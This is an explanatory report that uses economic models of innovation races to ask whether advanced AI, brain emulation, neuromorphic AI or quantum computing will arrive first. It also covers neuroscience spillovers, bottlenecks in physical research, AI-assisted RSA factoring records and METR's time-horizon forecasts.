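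Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model in a paper with the same main title, *Market structure and innovation*, and changed how the firms pay. In their version, each firm pays continuously until somebody wins. With more rivals, the race and the payments end sooner, so it is cheaper to spend at a high rate. An extra rival now leads each firm to spend more. The effect of competition on each firm's effort therefore depends on how firms pay, but in both versions more competitors bring the invention sooner.

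In these models, firms choose how much to spend but not which route to spend it on. So the models can help explain why competition would speed up AI development, but not why a developer would choose machine learning over another route.

The models also assume a constant hazard rate, so what a firm has already learned has no effect on its current effort (Doraszelski, 2003). *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, objects that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.

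In one model, a firm's hazard rate (its chance of succeeding at any moment, if it hasn't already) rises with experience, and the prize is too small for two firms to compete to the end without expecting a loss. If both gain experience at the same speed, the firm that starts slightly earlier stays ahead, and the other drops out immediately. If the work has two stages, the firm that is behind might still complete the first stage before the leader, and that chance can be enough to keep it competing. A firm that is behind needs some way to jump ahead, which a new technology might provide.

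### A known technology or a faster new one

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models a race in which developers also choose their route. Two firms compete to develop the same product, and the first to finish wins a fixed prize. Each firm has a fixed amount of resources and pays a constant running cost until the race ends. It can develop the product with a technology it already has, which succeeds at a rate of *L* a year. Or it can research a new technology, which it finds at a rate of *m*, and then develop the product with that at a higher rate, *H*. It can also divide its resources between the two.

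Kim and Poggi use COVID-19 vaccines as an example. Oxford–AstraZeneca and Janssen relied on viral vectors, which doctors had already used in Ebola outbreaks. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, which was not in practical use before the pandemic. Its developers first had to solve basic problems, such as protecting the RNA in the bloodstream, but could then develop a vaccine faster.

The old route takes 1/*L* years on average, and the new one takes 1/*m* + 1/*H*. Kim and Poggi assume that the new route is shorter on average, so a firm with no rival would always research first.

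Now suppose there is a rival that will finish at a constant rate of *r*, whatever the firm does. By the old route, the firm wins with a probability of *L* / (*L* + *r*). By the new route, it has to stay ahead of the rival twice, once while it researches and once while it develops the product, so its chance is

*m* / (*m* + *r*) × *H* / (*H* + *r*).

The two chances are equal when *r* is

*m* × *H* × (1/*L* − 1/*m* − 1/*H*).

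This is Kim and Poggi's threshold. The part in brackets is the average number of years the new route saves. Research is the better choice if the rival's rate is below the threshold, and the old technology is better if it is above. The running cost does not affect the choice, because the route with the better chance of winning also has the shorter expected race, and so the lower expected total cost.

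A real rival's rate changes during the race, because it develops at rate *L* with the old technology and at rate *H* once it has the new one. Kim and Poggi first consider the case in which each firm can see whether the other has found the new technology, and nobody can patent it. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own. If the threshold is above *H*, each firm researches until it has the new technology, even if the other finds it first. If the threshold is between *L* and *H*, both research until one succeeds, and the other then develops with the old technology. If it is below *L*, neither firm does any research.

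Say that development takes 10 years on average with the old technology and 2 years with the new one, so *L* is 0.1 and *H* is 0.5. The table shows how a firm's chance of winning by research depends on how long the research takes. The first row gives its chance of winning if it uses the old technology instead.

| Average time to find the new technology | Threshold | Chance of winning if the rival is using the old technology | Chance of winning if the rival has the new technology | What both firms do |
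|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research, old technology only | – | 50% | 17% | – |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 69% | 25% | Research, whatever the rival does |
| 5 years | 0.3 | 56% | 14% | Research until one succeeds, then the other falls back |
| 7 years | 0.07 | 49% | 11% | Use the old technology from the start |

In the five-year case, a firm whose rival has just found the new technology will probably lose, because the rival needs only about two more years. The firm's best remaining chance is to succeed quickly. The old technology requires one success and the new one requires two, so the firm stops researching the new technology and returns to the old one.

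In the seven-year case, neither firm tries the new route, even though it takes 9 years on average and the old route takes 10. The old route has an 18% chance of producing the product within two years, while the new one has only about a 10% chance. As in the earlier comparison of one step with five, the chance of finishing early matters more than the average time. With these values of *L* and *H*, a firm with no rival would do the research if it took up to 8 years on average. A firm with one rival would do it only if it took up to about 6.7 years, and if it took more than 4, the firm would stop once the rival succeeded.

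The two firms' caution does not necessarily delay the product. In the seven-year case, if both firms use the old technology, the first success comes after 5 years on average. If both tried the new route and kept their discoveries to themselves, the average would be about 5.3 years. It would fall to 4.5 years only if the first firm to find the new technology shared it with the other.

Kim and Poggi study only two firms, but the threshold also applies to a larger group of rivals that stay with the old technology, because their rates can be added together. When the research takes five years, the threshold is 0.3. A firm would choose research if it had two such rivals, with a combined rate of 0.2, but not if it had four. More competition therefore favors the old technology, at least while the rivals are using it.

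### When progress is secret

A firm often cannot tell whether its rival has found the new technology. The longer the race lasts, the more time the rival has had to find it. But a rival with the new technology would probably finish soon, so each month without a product is evidence that the rival has not found it. In the five-year case, with both firms researching, the estimated chance that the rival has the new technology rises towards but never exceeds 40%.

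The rival's expected rate of finishing is then at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so neither firm falls back, and one may spend years looking for something the other already has. The average wait for the product rises from 4.17 to 4.21 years, or by less than three weeks.

When research takes slightly longer, secrecy leads to a compromise. If finding the new technology takes 6.5 years on average, both firms put everything into research for about ten months. By then, each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has succeeded, and from then on it puts about 70% of its resources into the old technology.

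Secrecy does more harm when it prevents licensing. In the five-year case, the average wait would be only 3.5 years if the first firm to find the new technology licensed it to the other. Kim and Poggi show that when progress is public and the technology is patentable, the first firm to find it always patents it and sells its rival a license. When progress is private, the firm may prefer to keep its discovery secret. A patent application would show the rival that it is behind. The rival could then refuse the license and fall back on the old technology, which limits the fee it would agree to pay. Without an application, the rival may go on wasting time searching for the new technology.

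The choice depends on the size of the prize and on the "prior-use defense", a legal rule that lets a firm keep using a technology it found independently, even if somebody else has patented it. In the five-year case, if the defense always succeeds, both firms hide their discoveries once the prize is worth more than 5.8 times the average cost of developing the product alone with the old technology. If the defense succeeds no more than 75% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which they patent and license, however large the prize. So although firms need some prize to start, a larger one can delay the invention, in this example from 3.5 years to 4.2.

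### Easy projects and crowded fields

In Kim and Poggi's model, both routes lead to the same product, but in practice the quicker route often leads to something less valuable. Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation* that firms race to make easy inventions even when harder ones would be worth more to society. Firms are also biased towards harder inventions if these let them keep a larger share of the value they create.

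An example in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020) shows how racing produces the first bias. Invention A takes a year, invention B is available at once, and whichever comes first makes the other worthless. Suppose A is worth 10, after allowing for the delay, and B is worth 2. If all the firms work on A, each has an equal chance of winning. With four firms, each expects 2.5, which is more than the 2 it could get by switching to B. With six, each expects only about 1.7, so a firm does better to switch, and society gets B instead of the more valuable A.

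If a slow, major invention and a quick, minor one both rose in value by the same percentage, a fixed number of firms would make the same choices as before. But the higher value would attract more firms, and each would then have a smaller chance of winning with the major invention. A field can therefore shift towards quick, minor inventions because it has become more lucrative.

Bryan and Lemus warn that patents and prizes may not correct this, even if they produce the right total amount of research. To choose the right reward for an invention, a government would need to know what else the firms could have invented. Another proposal is to make small inventions less profitable. In *Research Races*, Llambias and Murphy (2026) find that high patent fees can encourage firms to focus on projects with large payoffs.

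Competition can also draw too many people into a valuable field. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) assumes a fixed number of researchers who choose between open problems. Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, worth 15 and 10. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. If they work on different problems, the total expected value is 7.5 + 5, or 12.5. If both choose the more valuable problem, it is 11.25. But the researcher on the lesser problem expects 5, and could expect about 5.6, half of 11.25, by switching. So both work on the more valuable problem.

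Over time, two further effects add to the crowding. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to move to a new one, and the winner ignores the losses this causes them. A good problem would also still be valuable later, but nobody has a reason to leave it, because a competitor would take it. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that researchers in a competitive market solve the best problems too soon. Their rough calculations suggest that these two effects could be far larger than the simple crowding in the example.

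Bryan and Lemus seem to say that firms neglect the most valuable work, while Hopenhayn and Squintani seem to say that firms crowd into it. The difference comes mostly from how hard the work is. Hopenhayn and Squintani call a field "hot" when it has a high expected return for each researcher, which a series of easy improvements can provide. Work on a very valuable but very hard invention may not be hot. On either account, a slow and difficult route will tend to get too few people if a quicker one nearby pays reasonably well.

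### What drug firms chose in 2020

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, tried to measure how much racing affects firms' choice of projects. They used a commercial database of drug projects to see what firms worked on in the first six months of COVID-19. Vaccines were slow to develop but valuable, and other drugs were quicker. The study stops in June 2020 because governments began to offer large vaccine subsidies in late May, which would have obscured the effect of competition.

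After the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, firms began joining the search for vaccines and treatments about six times as fast as before. Vaccine projects kept starting at about the same daily rate, but their share of new projects fell from 46% to 19% because nearly all the extra effort went into other drugs. Much of that effort went into testing existing drugs for a new use.

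Many of the later firms had never worked on vaccines, which could explain the change without any racing. But the share also fell, from 76% to 51%, among firms with experience of both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases. This is better evidence of racing, though it comes from only 80 projects, and the fall was only weakly significant once Bryan and colleagues controlled for firm size and age.

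In a model built to separate racing from other causes, firms join one at a time, see how many others are working on each kind of project, and make a permanent choice. Given the firms' actual choices, the model implies that a vaccine must have seemed worth about 41 times as much as another drug. The model was then used to calculate what a planner seeking the best result for society would have told the same firms to do.

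Of 347 projects, 81 were vaccines, whereas the planner would have chosen about 140. Most of this shortfall arose because firms bear the full cost of an invention but earn only part of its value to society. Bryan and colleagues took this value to be 2.7 times what the inventor earns. If firms had earned all of it, about 134 would have worked on vaccines. Racing accounts for the remaining 6, or about 10% of the shortfall. In a separate comparison of new compounds with existing drugs, the shortfall was smaller, at 28 firms, but racing accounted for about a third of it.

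The effect depended on how much competition the firms expected. The model's estimates here again assume that firms earn the full social value. If the firms that joined before March 11 had known how many others would follow, only about 108 firms would have chosen vaccines. If the firms that joined later had expected few further rivals, about 166 would have chosen vaccines, more than the planner wanted. Bryan and colleagues consider it fortunate that most of the experienced vaccine makers started early, before they could see how crowded the field would become.

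These estimates depend on strong assumptions. In the main version of the model, the race ends with the first success of any kind, but three Western vaccines completed final-stage trials in 2020 alone. The model also bases the difficulty of each project on the historical record, and the first vaccine was ready much sooner than that record suggested. Bryan and colleagues got similar results when they let a second invention keep half its value, and when they assumed that all the work would go 50% faster. The figure of 2.7 is harder to check because it comes from a rough calculation using the US income distribution. If it is too high, the shortfall is smaller and racing explains more than a tenth of it.

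Some racing probably took place. A version of the model in which firms ignored their rivals fitted the data worse, with a mean squared error 2.6 times as large. But the estimated effect of racing on vaccines was modest, and firms' inability to capture the full value of a vaccine mattered much more.

The study also compared two ways of getting firms to choose the planner's mix of projects. A subsidy for starting vaccine work would have cost a little over a third as much as a larger reward for the firm that succeeded. The subsidy was cheaper because it lowered the cost of choosing a vaccine at the start, whereas a firm would discount a reward by its small chance of winning.

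### AI and its rivals

These papers model firms seeking a prize in a market, and none covers advanced AI or brain emulation. The rest of this section applies their reasoning to those technologies, using invented numbers.

In a hypothetical example, machine learning is the known technology and emulation is the new one. An AI company expects its current methods to produce advanced AI in 3 years on average. Once it had all the necessary scans and neuroscience, it would need one more year to build a working emulation. With no rivals, the company would choose emulation only if the scanning and neuroscience took less than 2 years. With one equal rival, the limit would be 1.5 years. Meeting either limit seems unlikely, because the 2026 memo's minimum of six months to over a year already assumed help from advanced AI.

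On these numbers, the company would reject emulation with or without a rival, mainly because machine learning looks so much quicker. Competition lowers the limit by only six months. If progress in machine learning stalled and the company came to expect a 20-year wait, the limit with one rival would rise to about 18 years. Such a stall would therefore do far more to make emulation attractive than any reduction in competition.

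Competition is more likely to determine the choice when the routes would take similar amounts of time. A new learning algorithm might be slightly quicker on average than enlarging existing systems, but require a discovery first. This resembles the seven-year case, in which both firms keep to the methods they know. The incentive to use known methods would be stronger with five or six leading companies than with two, as long as most of them were enlarging existing systems.

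Competition could also push an emulation project towards neuromorphic AI. A company that scans brains would probably learn enough to build neuromorphic AI well before it could copy a particular brain. It might still finish the emulation first if it had no competitors, but with several, waiting would risk losing everything to a rival that released a cruder system sooner. Bostrom's worry that promoting emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead therefore seems more serious if competing commercial firms do the work.

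A charity or a public laboratory has less need to be first, so it might be more willing to finish a difficult project. But Bryan and colleagues note that a large non-profit taking on the difficult project may push commercial firms further towards quick ones, because it is one more competitor that might win.

Fusion and quantum computing offer different rewards from AI, so they are not alternative routes for an AI company, but they compete with AI for some of the same physicists, engineers and investors. If AI is a hot field in Hopenhayn and Squintani's sense, too many of these people will work on it, and AI will arrive earlier and the other technologies later than would be best. This argument assumes that the supply of talent is fixed and that additional AI researchers mostly duplicate others' work. It considers only wasted effort, not safety, which other models of AI races include.

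The winner-takes-all assumption fits AI less well than patents. AI companies sell products long before they reach advanced AI, and a company that arrived second might still have a large business. The less a company loses by coming second, the less reason it has to prefer a route that could succeed early over one that takes less time on average. Large companies can also raise more money and pursue two routes at once, whereas the firms in Kim and Poggi's model have to take resources from one route to give to the other.

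Kim and Poggi's result about secrecy may apply better to advanced AI. The prize for advanced AI would be very large compared with the cost of developing it, and a company can keep a training method secret more easily than a drug, which it has to describe to regulators. A company that found a much better method would therefore have good reason to hide it. Its rivals would keep searching for the method, and advanced AI would arrive somewhat later than if the company had shared it, leaving slightly more time for emulation or another technology to arrive first.

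## Does progress on one technology speed up the others?

Researchers working on one technology often discover things that help people working on another. Bostrom, for example, feared that work on brain emulation would produce neuromorphic AI. In the other direction, AI software that traces neurons for biologists helps work on emulation. Like cheaper chips, such discoveries change the order of arrival only if they help one technology more than its rival.

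### From brain research to AI

An emulation needs nearly all the details of a brain, whereas neuromorphic AI may need only a few of its principles. In The Conversation, Bostrom pointed out that people already know some of these principles: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Researchers trying to emulate a brain might find the few that are missing, and programmers could then combine them with ordinary engineering to build an AI without getting the biology right. Bostrom therefore expected neuromorphic AI to come before even a distorted copy of a mind. He disliked this path because its developers could succeed without fully understanding what they were building.

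Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, examined the problem by listing what each route requires.

| Input | AI designed from scratch | Neuromorphic AI | Whole brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Needed | Needed | Needed, probably in larger amounts |
| AI research | Needed | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Neuroscience | Not needed | Needed, mainly for general principles | Needed, mainly for details |
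| Nanoscale neural probes | Not needed | Helpful | Probably necessary |

Most of these inputs also help one another. Faster computers let researchers test more algorithms, and better AI helps engineers design chips. Both help neuroscientists and nanotechnologists, and nanotechnologists may supply new materials for chips. Funding almost any of the inputs would therefore bring all three routes closer. Eth looked for an input that would favor emulation over neuromorphic AI, and chose the probes.

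Nanoscale neural probes would be tiny sensors that record electrical and chemical activity at many places in a living brain at once, at a finer scale than single cells. Nobody had built them when Eth wrote. An electron microscope shows fine structure but destroys the tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes that record single cells cannot cover a large circuit. Eth thought an emulation would need recordings at this finer scale because much of the brain's processing happens within cells and synapses. Neuromorphic AI could do without these recordings, since programmers could fill any gaps in their knowledge of the brain with their own algorithms.

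Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier proposed combining destructive scans with laboratory experiments on neurons, instead of using probes. Eth was very doubtful, because neurons in a dish can behave differently from neurons in a brain. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI supports the older plan and argues that nobody is likely to find a way to read a whole living brain without damaging it. Both could be partly right, since probes in animals might reveal the general rules by which synapses work, and a destructive scan could then record how one person's neurons connect.

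Probes would also favor neuromorphic AI over AI designed from scratch, but Eth argues that this drawback matters less than their effect on whether emulation or neuromorphic AI comes first. A few years matter more when two technologies would arrive at about the same time, as neuromorphic AI and emulation probably would because they share most of their inputs. AI designed from scratch could arrive much earlier or much later than either.

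In an invented example, neuromorphic AI arrives four years before emulation on average, with a standard deviation of four years. AI designed from scratch arrives ten years before neuromorphic AI on average, with a standard deviation of 20 years. If both gaps are normally distributed, emulation has a 16% chance of arriving before neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI has a 31% chance of arriving before AI designed from scratch. If the probes shorten both average gaps by three years, emulation's chance rises to 40%, but neuromorphic AI's chance rises only to 36%. If the two gaps are also independent, the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives before both of the others falls from 26% to 22%.

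The result depends on emulation being close behind neuromorphic AI. If the gap were 20 years instead of four, emulation would have almost no chance of coming first, with or without the probes. The probes would then mainly raise neuromorphic AI's chance of coming first, from 31% to 36%.

### Is emulation research harmful?

In online debates about AI risk, critics of emulation research argue that emulation would indeed be far behind. A working emulation has to reproduce many aspects of the brain, from the firing of single neurons to changes in gene activity over hours or days. Some are much harder to record than others, so researchers will probably learn to record the easy ones years before the hard ones. In the meantime they will have partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and the tools for making more. AI companies are well placed to turn these into more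 capable AI. On this view, a complete human emulation would be very valuable, but a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and most projects would end in that range.

The critics consider several ways to avoid this. A project could keep its results secret until the emulation worked, but the critics doubt that such a large and long effort could prevent leaks. It could use machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge of the brain, but that would make the system more capable without making it more human, which would weaken the reason for wanting an emulation. Or it could copy only the fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes by which a brain learns. The copy might behave like a person for half a minute, but it could not form new long-term memories, and the critics doubt it would be more useful than a language model.

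They hesitantly make an exception for connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. The case for connectomics starts from a theory that the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the instincts behind compassion. Someone who understood the learning algorithms first could build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about people, so it would be better to understand the drives first. Defenders of connectomics say that most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are studying the cortex instead.

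A wiring map would help researchers understand the brain's drives more than its learning algorithms. The connections in the cortex mostly reflect what one brain has learned, like the parameters of a trained AI model, and reveal little about how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialized circuits, which researchers can't understand without knowing what connects to what. If a human wiring map already existed when somebody worked out the brain's algorithms, neuromorphic AI and emulation might arrive almost together, as Eth's argument requires.

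The theory behind this defense is a personal view, not a consensus among neuroscientists. Even with a complete wiring map, emulation might come years after neuromorphic AI, for example if the brain stores some memories in gene activity inside neurons, which the map would miss. But both sides would prefer the brain's learning algorithms to stay undiscovered for now, and they disagree mostly about which kinds of brain data would reveal them. The case against recording how synapses change during learning seems much stronger than the case against mapping where synapses are.

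### How much would emulation funding speed up AI?

The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would bring AI forward by about a day. The estimate multiplies two rough figures. Neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The product is 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days.

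The answer does not depend on how far away AI is, because two effects cancel out. If AI is 20 years away instead of 10, neuroscience can contribute to twice as much AI progress, but the $100 million is half as large a share of neuroscience spending over that period.

The 3% rests mainly on the history of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Of the 20 major innovations the memo lists, two came directly from the study of the brain: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, a design for analyzing images. Five have a weaker connection to brain research, and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo also compares budgets. AI companies spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, and they would be making a very expensive mistake by not funding more neuroscience if it contributed much more than its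 small share of the total.

The memo's full range is 0.2 to 4 days. The upper end assumes that neuroscience contributes 10% of AI progress. This would be the case if, for example, there were a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience provides an insight AI researchers are missing, saving them five years.

The critics of emulation research accept that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but they attribute this to how little anyone yet understands about the brain. Researchers who came close to a real emulation would understand far more. This is a fair objection to using the past as a guide, but the correction has to be large for $100 million to matter. If we use the 10% figure and assume that a dollar spent on emulation is ten times as likely to produce the insight as an average dollar spent on neuroscience, the $100 million would bring AI forward by about 26 days.

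The estimate is much less useful for a $10 billion program, which would be several times what the world spends on the relevant neuroscience in a year, according to the memo. The history of deep learning doesn't show what such an effort would reveal. The field receives only tens of millions of dollars a year, so it probably has a negligible effect on when advanced AI arrives.

### From AI to its rivals

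AI can do more for its rivals than they have done for it, but it does not speed up all their work equally. Say that a rival still needs *D* years of digital work, such as design, simulation and data analysis, and *P* years of physical steps, such as growing cells or building a reactor. If AI makes the digital work *s* times as fast and does not affect the physical steps, the remaining time is

*D* / *s* + *P*.

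With 30 years of digital work, a 100-fold speed-up and 10 physical years, the project takes 30 / 100 + 10 = 10.3 years. Without AI it would take 40 years, so AI makes it only about four times as fast. Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law. The table compares this mostly digital rival with one whose work is mostly physical.

| Speed-up of the digital work | 30 digital years and 10 physical years | 5 digital years and 20 physical years |
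|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 25 years |
| 3-fold | 20 years | 21.7 years |
| 10-fold | 13 years | 20.5 years |
| 100-fold | 10.3 years | 20.1 years |
| Unlimited | 10 years | 20 years |

Without AI, the mostly physical technology arrives 15 years before the mostly digital one. Making digital work three times faster is enough to reverse that order. But if advanced AI is less than ten years away, faster digital work cannot make either technology arrive before it, because the physical steps alone take at least ten years.

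The same arithmetic is useful for checking predictions about science as a whole. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Even if AI made digital work instant, this tenfold speed-up would be possible only if the steps that AI cannot speed up account for no more than a tenth of the total time.

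Many scientists already report that work is piling up at the physical steps of research. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

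Checking AI's results takes up some of the time it saves. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the results. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

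The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and it may include too many frequent AI users because the team recruited through online panels. It also does not measure how many more discoveries the scientists made. But *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a compatible pattern in the ChatGPT records of 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. In an accompanying survey, 98% of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may well be right, since a large bottleneck still allows a modest speed-up.

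Some physical work can also become digital. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* described a common specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic reports that the standard reduces this to hours or minutes. One of its uses is calibrating the lasers of a quantum computer, so AI is already helping with some of the physical work in quantum computing. However, the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratory automation works mostly for some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

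AI can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs by choosing the most informative ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once hypotheses are easy to generate, a laboratory's main problem is deciding which to test. Better choices would shorten the physical work even if each experiment took as long as before.

### Emulation after advanced AI

Whole brain emulation requires a very large amount of digital work. When researchers mapped a cubic millimeter of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. The 2026 memo predicts that advanced AI will make these corrections at almost no cost, design the experiments, and write the simulation software.

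The physical work would remain. Technicians or robots would have to divide the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimeter. Preparing and scanning a block would take four or five days, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. Scanning them all within a year would require roughly 16,000 microscopes, and the world makes only a few hundred comparable ones a year. The microscopes are fairly simple, so a large factory could probably make enough, but someone would still have to build the factory.

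Researchers would also need to learn how neurons change with experience. One way is to grow neurons, stimulate them, and then preserve and examine them to see what changed. Testing on mice would not be useful until these experiments had produced some results. This partly explains the memo's estimate of at least six months, and more likely over a year. Even the six-month estimate assumes spending of around $10 billion and success at the first attempt.

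Advanced AI might replace some of these experiments with simulations that model synapses molecule by molecule. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, although it yields more information. Better algorithms could reduce that cost, but cells grown in a dish would still need time to mature. A new way to scan brains is less likely, according to the memo. The scan has to extract several petabytes of information at a resolution of about 15 nanometers, and no known method could do that in living tissue without damaging it.

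A one-year lag would be very short for such a difficult technology, but emulations would still come too late to help manage the arrival of advanced AI unless AI developers were willing to wait for them.

### Codebreaking without a quantum computer

AI can also produce part of another technology's expected effect before that technology exists. For example, a large quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used encryption system. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. Ordinary computers can factor small keys, but the work grows rapidly with the key's length.

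The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that two people broke it in September 2026 using AI coding agents. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19. Weis published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Neither Lu nor Weis used a quantum computer. The agents adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work for the second record at ten days and about 30 processor-years, or some 1,100 processors running continuously.

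These records came from faster engineering rather than a new mathematical attack, so they do not threaten the longer keys in common use. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit number. At that rate, a hundred million processors would need more than 10,000 years to factor one.

Old 1024-bit keys are in more danger. By the standard formula for factoring difficulty, they are only about 30 times as hard to factor as the September record, so an organization with 10,000 similar processors might need about a month if the software scaled well. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers found more efficient ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Nobody had publicly factored a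 1024-bit RSA key by the start of December.

Quantum computers are still far from doing this themselves. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored on quantum hardware with Shor's algorithm, the standard quantum method for factoring. It also cites a 2025 estimate that breaking a 2048-bit key would take just under a million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

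Another AI result expanded what a future quantum computer could do. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, which cryptographers developed to replace RSA because they expected it to resist quantum attack. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than the exponential time that would make an attack impractical.

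The attack would need a large quantum computer, so nobody can use it today. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on structured lattices. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organizations to keep replacing RSA.

Published work has therefore not broken 2048-bit RSA or the new lattice standards, but there may be other findings that are not public. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. US officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

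The two kinds of result have opposite effects on the order of arrival. Governments would have less reason to pay for a quantum computer to break RSA keys if AI made it possible to break more of them on ordinary computers, but they will have more reason to pay for one if AI finds more things that only a quantum computer can do. It would also matter more whether organizations had adopted secure encryption before the machine arrived.

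### Competition for chips, people and money

AI can slow the development of other technologies by using resources they need. The 2026 memo's central estimate is that one human emulation would need 20,000 H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The emulation might think at up to five times human speed, but even then the equivalent of one human hour of work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. A company that wanted the most work from its chips would use them for AI rather than for an emulation.

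High demand for AI chips also pays for the development of better ones, which would eventually help an emulation project. The shortage therefore most harms a rival that needs chips soon. An emulation project that is still collecting brain data can wait for prices to fall.

People would be harder to replace. Many of the skills used to trace neurons and fit models to their activity are also useful to AI companies, which can pay far more than universities. Brain emulation is a small field, and it would lose over a tenth of its workforce if AI companies hired 50 of its researchers. AI software could do some of those researchers' digital work, but the field would still need people who know how to prepare brain tissue or record from living animals.

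The net effect of an AI boom on a rival technology depends on how much of the work needed to develop that technology is physical. Suppose AI makes digital work three times as fast but draws away a quarter of the people and money behind the physical steps, so that these take a third longer. The mostly digital rival in the earlier table would then arrive in about 23 years instead of 40, while the mostly physical one would take about 28 years instead of 25.

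## Which technology do forecasters expect first, and on what evidence?

Forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive before whole brain emulation, in most cases by decades. There is plenty of recent evidence about AI, though people disagree about what it shows. Evidence about the other technologies is more limited, and some of it predates the AI results of 2026.

### Advanced AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the longest horizon of any model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If horizons kept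 growing at that rate, about tenfold a year, then by late 2027 a model would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person nearly seven working weeks.

Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Advanced AI would have to do both kinds of work, so the 27-hour figure may overstate how close it is.

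METR's time horizon trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is about four months of progress at METR's pace. However, METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

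Another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did more to change forecasts. METR's researchers, who had access to internal information, concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

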